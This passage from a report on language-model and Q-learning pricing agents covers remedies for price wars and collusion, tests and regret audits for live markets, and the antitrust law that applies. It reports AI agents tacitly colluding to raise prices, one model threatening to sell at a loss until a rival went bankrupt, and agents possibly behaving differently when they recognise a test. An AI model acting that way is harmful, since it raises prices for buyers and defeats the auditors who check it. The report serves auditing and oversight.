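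Q-learning programs responded in roughly this way in the 2020 version of the paper. Under the simple rule, with every buyer seeing one seller, prices in the two-seller market fell by 7% and buyers' surplus fell by about as much. Under the second rule, with 96% of buyers seeing one seller, prices fell by 18% and buyers' surplus rose by 25%. Much of the gain disappeared when the rule covered all buyers. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a hidden seller then sold nothing over a wide range of prices and could not learn that a lower price would help. Buyers gained up to 50% when the programs also tracked which seller had the display.

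The paper did not test language model sellers, and its sellers never go bankrupt. Karten and colleagues found that more firms failed when customers compared more sellers, which suggests a risk in markets with overheads. Steering nearly everyone to the cheapest seller concentrates sales in much the same way, so it could end a cartel and then leave buyers with a single seller.

Platforms may also have little reason to adopt such rules. Both rules reduced revenue per customer in the tested markets, so a platform that takes a share of revenue would gain only if lower prices attracted enough new customers. A platform can also earn more by selling prominent positions than by giving them to sellers with low prices. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) models a platform that takes a commission on sellers' winning bids. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' summary of that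 work, the platform and the sellers can separately learn to exploit the biases of buyers' shopping agents, which harms buyers even without an agreement between the platform and the sellers.

### Remedies that help with one problem and worsen the other

In the table, "no trial" means that none of the studies discussed here tested the effect with language model agents.

| Remedy | Effect on price wars | Effect on collusion |
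|---|---|---|
| Price floor at cost | Tested: fewer bankruptcies if all sellers have it, but not when buyers compare every seller | No trial |
| Cap on bids or spending | No trial | No trial; a cap below value would lower bids |
| Fewer price changes | No trial | No trial; little effect in theory |
| Longer horizon in the prompt | Tested: prices rise from price-war levels | Tested: worse |
| Referral to a person | No trial | No trial |
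| Written ban or warning | Tested: started a price war with one model | Tested: from no effect to a large one |
| Monitoring with fines | No trial | Tested: much less market division |
| Damages that grow with the overcharge | Tested: no price war | Tested: prices close to competitive |
| Request to revise, or veto | Tested: a request pushed one model below the competitive level | Tested: depends on the model |
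| Extra seller with random prices | Tested: prices below competitive | Tested: high prices ended |
| Replaced agent or wiped memory | No trial | Tested only for approval of work |
| Steering to cheaper sellers | No trial; more comparison led to more bankruptcies | Tested only with Q-learning |

The remedies for spirals that invite collusion, and the remedies for collusion that worsen spirals, push prices in one direction with nothing to stop them at the competitive level. A longer horizon makes every price cut less attractive, including cuts from the monopoly price. An extra seller takes customers from the other sellers whether they are colluding or not.

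A market could use both a price floor at cost and damages for overcharging, because each leaves a range of prices unrestricted. The floor might also weaken a cartel, because members could no longer threaten to sell at a loss until a rival went bankrupt, a threat Claude Opus 4.8 made in Vending-Bench Arena. It would not remove the milder threat of returning to competitive prices, which is enough to sustain collusion among patient sellers. None of the experiments combined the two remedies.

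Garra could calculate exact damages because the experiment's demand formula gives the competitive price. A regulator would have to estimate that price from costs and sales. If it used the two-seller figure of 1.47 in a market with four sellers, where the competitive price is 1.33, the sellers could set prices a fifth of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price without paying damages. If it used 1.33 in a market with two sellers, it would penalise them for charging the competitive price.

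## How can a live market of agents be tested?

Regulators need to estimate the competitive price to set damages, and so does anyone who wants to know whether a group of pricing agents is competing, colluding or heading for a price war. Past prices alone are rarely enough to tell, because they don't show how a seller would have responded to a price cut that no rival made. A tester can find out by running the agents in a copy of the market and changing one thing at a time.

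### Building the copy

The copy has to include everything that shapes an agent's prices. Bichler and colleagues warn that auditing only the prompt and the model is not enough. The tester also needs the price history in the form the agent sees it, the agent's memory and tools, how often it acts, and any ordinary software that rounds or limits its prices. Small details can affect prices. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained pricing agents based on a very small language model, then added a line to their prompts that gave a reference price of 1.34. Most agents opened at that price, and 12 of the 19 tested kept to it.

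Testers can build on *Magentic Marketplace*, open-source market software from Bansal and colleagues that lets agents search, send messages, propose orders and pay. Simple rule-based programs connect to it in the same way as language models, so both can compete in one market. Testers still have to supply realistic costs and demand.

The tester can take costs from the sellers' accounts but has to estimate demand from sales at different prices, and an error in that estimate changes the result. Suppose two sellers in the logit market charge 1.60, which gives a price index of 0.28. If the tester overestimates differentiation, taking *μ* to be 0.30 instead of 0.25, the competitive price appears to be 1.55 and the index only 0.13. Reporting results for a range of plausible benchmarks is safer.

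The agents then play against several kinds of rival and under several conditions.

| Test | What the result can reveal |
|---|---|
| No rival | Whether the agent can find a profitable price at all |
| Copies of the agent | Prices if every seller buys the same product |
| Other vendors' models | Whether the agent leads prices up or follows |
| A rule that always charges slightly less than the agent | Whether the agent holds its price, matches or starts a price war |
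| A rule that always charges the competitive price | Whether the agent comes down |
| Ten times as many rounds | Whether high prices are still falling |
| Rivals' prices hidden, or history summarised | Whether high prices depend on watching rivals |
| Messages allowed, then blocked | Whether the agents agree on prices |
| Only the current round counts | Whether high prices depend on concern for the future |
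| A known last round | Whether fear of retaliation keeps prices up |
| A different currency unit | Whether the agent is attached to a particular number |

One test is to tell the agents which round is last. They then know that no rival can retaliate afterwards, so if prices stay high in that round, fear of retaliation is a poor explanation.

The currency test multiplies every price and cost by ten, which leaves the price index of any equilibrium unchanged, whether competitive or collusive. Tran and Yu ran it on seven set-ups with openly available models, and the index changed in six. The agents in those six were responding to the size of the numbers rather than to market conditions, so a high price in one currency was little evidence of collusion.

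Testers can also use simple rivals to check whether a high price depends on a particular partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched their Q-learning programs with nine scripted rivals. The programs' average price index was 0.67 against the partners they had trained with. The index was 0.12 against a rival that always charged the competitive price and only 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price.

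### Forcing one price cut

Calvano and colleagues forced a Q-learning program to cut its price for one round and watched how its rivals responded. Tran and Yu adapted this test to language models, whose answers vary from one call to the next. They copy a running market, including its histories, its notes and the random numbers that will be used to sample the models' words. One copy continues undisturbed. In the other, they replace one seller's next price with a lower one and then let both agents continue. Any difference between the copies should come from the cut.

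In an invented example, two sellers in the logit market have charged 1.80 for many rounds, each earning 0.327 a round. The tester lowers one seller's price to 1.60 in round 1, and that seller earns 0.363. The table shows three possible replies.

| Reply | Rival's price, rounds 1 to 5 | Gain or loss from the cut over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 1.80, 1.80, 1.80, 1.80, 1.80 | +0.04 |
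| Short punishment and return | 1.80, 1.50, 1.60, 1.70, 1.80 | −0.13 |
| Slide without recovery | 1.80, 1.60, 1.55, 1.50, 1.47 | −0.81 |

(The seller that cut its price returns to 1.80 in the first case and matches its rival's price from round 2 in the other two. In the third case, both stay at 1.47.)

If the rival doesn't react to a price cut, nothing is enforcing the high price, and a seller that discovered this could profitably undercut for as long as it liked. The rival may be keeping its price high out of habit, because it misreads demand or because it didn't notice the cut. A reward-punishment strategy would produce a short punishment that makes the cut unprofitable. If prices slide after the cut, a seller that punishes forever would probably drop to the competitive price at once, while a series of small steps looks more like ordinary competition set off by the cut.

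A short-sighted seller also lowers its price in response to a cut, so the tester has to compare the reply with what such a seller would do. In this example, the short-sighted seller's best reply falls from 1.61 to 1.53, or 0.43 per unit of the cut. Tran and Yu put the figure between 0.29 and 0.44, depending on the prices and the size of the cut. In the second row, the rival lowers its price by 0.30 after a cut of 0.20, or 1.5 per unit, which is hard to explain without punishment.

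A return to the old price is weaker evidence, since most pairs of Q-learning programs also return after a forced price rise. In trials by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, even pairs of programs with random tables returned 70% of the time, though they took almost three times as long as trained pairs. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains how programs with short memories can return to the old price. They can't count rounds of punishment, so they match each other's low price and then both raise their prices in small steps until they reach the old level. A language model that reads 100 past rounds can count them, so its punishments may follow a different pattern.

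Tran and Yu's trained agents show why the test is useful. They trained some agents against a rival that copied the agent's last price, and others against one that kept undercutting. When agents of either kind played their own copies, both sellers charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. The first kind ignored a 10% price cut, so the cut was profitable. The second kind matched it, and in the main example the cut lost money. But this happened in only four of nine training runs, and the punishment was weak. The sellers were charging more than the monopoly price, so a matched cut of up to 5% left them both better off.

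Among nine untrained set-ups not told to punish price cuts, only GPT-5.2 did so. It matched a 10% cut in full, whereas a short-sighted seller would have matched about a third of it. But its prices looked like a cartel's in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not reliably above the competitive level. An agent can therefore be ready to punish price cuts even in a market where prices are mostly not collusive.

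The test has practical limits. When Tran and Yu compared two copies without any price cut, models run on their own machines gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of calls, but models reached through OpenAI's service did so in only 23% to 45%. Testers who use such a service need many repetitions. A one-round cut also misses sellers that punish only large or lasting cuts, so testers should vary the cut's size and length.

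When programs have simple memories, a tester can examine every possible situation. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, did this for Q-learning programs that see only the last pair of prices. They drew a point for each pair and an arrow to the pair that the programs would choose next. Many arrows lead straight to the competitive price in a competitive market, while many paths in a collusive one pass through a punishment price before returning to the high price. Across 1,800 pairs of programs, three features of these maps correlated with the profit index at strengths between 0.57 and 0.67.

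The maps require no estimates of cost or demand, but they can miss collusion sustained by permanent punishment. In a small market with three possible prices, the method classed 28 equilibria as competitive, but 27 of them also contained a high price sustained by the threat of a permanent return to the low one. A language model's prompt can take far too many forms to map completely, so a tester can only sample prompts.

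### Auditing regret

A regret audit works from a seller's records, without a copy of the market or access to the agent. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that each seller record its price, its sales and the probabilities its program used to draw the price. The auditor also needs a plausible range for the seller's unit cost, but not the demand formula or the rivals' prices.

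The records show sales only at the price the seller charged, so the auditor uses the random variation in the program's prices to estimate what other prices would have earned. If the program charges 1.60 in 5% of rounds, each of those rounds counts twenty times in the estimate for 1.60. From these estimates, the auditor calculates the seller's swap regret, which is the average gain from replacing each price it used with the best alternative. The auditor repeats the calculation for every plausible value of the seller's cost, and the seller passes if the lowest result is below a set threshold.

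Two sellers charging the monopoly price in the logit market would both fail the test if the auditor knew their costs, even if the threat of retaliation made undercutting unwise.

An audit of external regret alone would miss some collusion. In an example by Hartline and colleagues, one seller can recognise buyers who value both products at no more than 0.50. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price for all buyers would earn it more, so it has no external regret. But it would gain by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, so it has swap regret.

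A pass means that, for at least one plausible cost, the seller's prices were close to its best replies during the period covered. If every seller passes and the costs are right, prices can't have stayed far above the competitive level. The auditor has to check every seller, since one with low regret can still be part of a high-priced market. The auditor can't infer from a pass what the same program will do next month.

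The largest gap in the audit is that the auditor may not know a seller's costs. Suppose a seller with a unit cost of 1 and its rival both charge the monopoly price of 1.93. That price would be the seller's best reply if its unit cost were 1.53, so the seller passes unless the auditor can rule out such a cost. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) reports this effect with Q-learning sellers, whose regret was high when the auditor used a narrow range around the true cost but low when the range extended far above it. The audit also misses sellers that ignore information that would have led them to charge less.

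The 2024 audit requires a program to give every possible price some chance in each round. The refined version drops this requirement and assumes the highest regret consistent with the records. This protects buyers but penalizes a seller that never tries other prices. For example, if a seller with a known cost of 1 always charges 1.93, nothing in its records rules out that every buyer would have bought at 1.92. The seller therefore fails by a wide margin, even if 1.93 was its best price.

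Hartline and colleagues' audit may often be hard to apply to language model agents. An agent that names a single price doesn't give the probabilities the audit uses, and many such agents rarely change their price once it has settled. Hartline and colleagues suggest substituting the mix of prices over a period, which works if the pricing rule changes slowly. An agent that states probabilities for a list of prices, as in one of Bichler and colleagues' set-ups, would be easier to audit. The audit also needs so much data that Hartline and colleagues recommend it for online markets with very frequent sales.

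A seller can fail the audit without colluding. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* notes that the audit flags sellers whose programs make statistical mistakes as well as those whose programs learn strategies like tit-for-tat, which copies a rival's last move. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good pricing programs are easy to obtain. The audit is also much less sensitive to price wars than to monopoly pricing. When four sellers all charge 1.14, each has a regret of about 0.01 a round, compared with 0.15 at the monopoly price.

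### What the agents write, and whether they recognise a test

Reading an agent's notes is quicker than any of these tests, but the notes can mislead. Lee found forms of "collude" or "collusion" in 34% of the notes written by DeepSeek agents, 23% of Gemini's, 21% of Claude's and 0.1% of GPT's. An auditor who searched for those words would investigate DeepSeek first, although markets with four DeepSeek sellers had a much lower profit index than those with four Gemini or four Claude sellers. DeepSeek agents described their prices as tacit collusion even in runs that had settled near the competitive price.

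Threats in the notes can be empty too. In Tran and Yu's experiments, some openly available models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. In a trading game, agents that could send messages mostly proposed acting together, yet none responded to a forced deviation. Notes are most useful for deciding what to test. Messages between sellers matter more, because they may amount to an agreement whether or not the sellers keep to it.

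A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Hartline and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars had software that reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road. A language model could do something similar without a hidden instruction. In the vending machine test, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the benchmark's paper. The logit market with prices of 1.47 and 1.93 appears in many papers, so a model may recognise that as well.

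Testers can reduce this risk by using real product names, costs and price histories. They can also give the agent an input it received in the live market and compare its answer with the price it set at the time. If the two differ by more than the model's normal variation, either the copy is incomplete or the model is treating the test differently from the live market. A seller could avoid the problem by making a real price cut in some towns and comparing them with similar towns where its price stayed the same. Tran and Yu suggest this comparison of matched markets when an agent can't be copied, though the results will be less precise.

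### How many runs are enough?

An average price can hide differences between runs. Half of Lee's runs with four DeepSeek sellers ended near the competitive price and half settled between 1.60 and 2.20, so the average of 1.51 describes neither group. Lee therefore sorts runs into five categories: near monopoly, partly collusive, near competitive, above the monopoly level and below cost.

Some runs never settle, and leaving them out would bias the result towards stable prices. Of Tran and Yu's eight sessions with GPT-5.2, two reached cartel-like prices, one settled above the monopoly price, one had unequal prices, two settled at low prices, and two still had falling prices at round 100. A tester should run every market for the same number of rounds and report how many were still changing at the end.

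More rounds don't make up for too few runs. Lee found that profits in different 50-round stretches of the same run were strongly correlated (0.75 to 0.99), so four such stretches provide about as much information as 1.0 to 1.2 separate runs.

The rarer the outcome a tester wants to detect, the more runs are needed. If one market in 20 ends in collusion, 20 runs have a 36% chance of missing it, and it takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Small samples also give very rough estimates. Two cartel-like sessions out of eight are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 65%.

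Testers should choose the main outcome, the number of runs and the rule for a pass before they see any results. Someone who makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Tran and Yu, for example, found two significant results in 140 tests of their trading agents and attributed them to chance. They also disclose that they chose GPT-5.2's two cartel-like sessions for a second test after seeing the prices. Repeating the whole test is another safeguard. Lee collected the runs in two batches of ten, and the batches differed significantly in only one of 11 markets.

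### What to watch in a live market

A platform or regulator can look for warning signs before it has access to any agent. The most direct sign is the sellers' margin over cost. If margins rise when costs and demand have not changed, the sellers may be colluding. Prices below unit cost suggest a price war or predation.

Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, since they also occur in competitive markets. A run of small cuts followed by a large jump is also ambiguous. The average margin over the whole cycle is more informative than either the cuts or the jump.

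Changes in cost are especially informative. The table shows what happens in the two-seller logit market when both sellers' unit cost rises from 1.00 to 1.10.

| How the sellers price | Price before | Price after | Share of the increase passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitively | 1.47 | 1.56 | 90% |
| As a joint monopoly | 1.93 | 1.95 | 28% |
| Cost plus 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 100% |
| Fixed price | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0% |

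These percentages depend on the shape of demand, and in some markets a monopoly passes on more than the full cost increase. An observer would have to estimate demand before drawing strong conclusions from a single response. But a price that does not change with costs at all suggests habit rather than competition or well-planned collusion. Some of Tran and Yu's trained agents followed the rule in the third row and charged cost plus half a unit, whatever their rival did.

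Another natural test occurs when sellers change their agents. If prices fall when one seller switches to a different model, or rise when two sellers adopt the same product, the observer knows which agents to examine first. Ideally, the observer would compare the price change with price changes in similar markets where no seller switched.

### Evidence from earlier pricing software

The study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024) is the best-known example of this kind of comparison. Margins rose only where both local rivals had adopted pricing software, which suggests that the software weakened competition and did not simply set better prices. However, the researchers had to infer adoption from sudden changes in stations' pricing.

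Other studies cover more of the economy but provide weaker evidence about the cause. Fish and colleagues cite work by Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010. Markups also grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. These firms may differ from others in ways that would raise their markups anyway, and higher markups can come from better pricing as well as weaker competition. Eschenbaum and Meylahn cite a study by Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) that links shared rental software to higher US rents during economic recoveries.

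None of this evidence shows what language models do in real markets. The German software became widely available in 2017, and a count of AI pricing jobs doesn't separate language models from older methods. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that language model pricing was too recent to have produced large-scale public data.

### The law, and what records to demand

US courts generally require evidence of an agreement. Hartline and colleagues explain that tacit collusion alone does not violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. One reason is that a judge can't easily order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. EU law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", which require some form of coordination, but leaves firms free to adapt independently to their rivals' prices. Agents that respond only to public prices may therefore fall outside both prohibitions.

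Recent US measures mostly concern shared software and data. The Justice Department sued RealPage, a supplier of rent-setting software, in 2024 over the sharing of confidential information between landlords. The settlement proposed in November 2025 would stop the software from using competitors' non-public data to set current rents and from training on non-public data less than a year old. It would not affect agents that learn only from public prices.

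California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data. It bans using these algorithms as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or forcing others to adopt the prices the algorithms recommend. It also lets plaintiffs bring a case with less detail than before. The law may not apply to two shops that independently build agents on the same general-purpose model.

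The Justice Department has also warned firms not to blame their software. Fish and colleagues quote 2026 remarks by Daniel Glad, a senior official in its antitrust division: "'The model did it' is not compliance." Glad said a company can't claim to have a serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. The remarks give firms a reason to test their agents and keep the results, but don't remove the need to prove an agreement.

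Garra suggests that oversight of language model agents may have to cover their instructions, written reasoning and responses to past prices, as well as code and outcomes. To repeat the tests described above, an authority could ask for:

- the model's name and version, its settings, and the dates of any changes
- every prompt as the agent received it, including the price history, and every reply and note
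- all prices and sales, the unit costs given to the agent, and any probabilities from which it drew its prices
- messages to or from rivals, and data obtained through a shared supplier
- corrections made by staff or by other software before a price took effect
- a working copy of the agent, or supervised access to one

Source code would add little, because it reveals little about how a large neural network will behave. Access to a working copy is more useful but harder to guarantee, because another company usually owns the model and may later withdraw that version. An authority that expects to test agents with forced price cuts should therefore do so while the model is still available.

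Firms also have reasons to keep these records private. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm that advises against publicly disclosing information about pricing algorithms, because regulators might treat disclosure as a signal to competitors. Disclosing the records confidentially to the authority would avoid that risk, whereas publishing every seller's pricing rules could help rivals coordinate.
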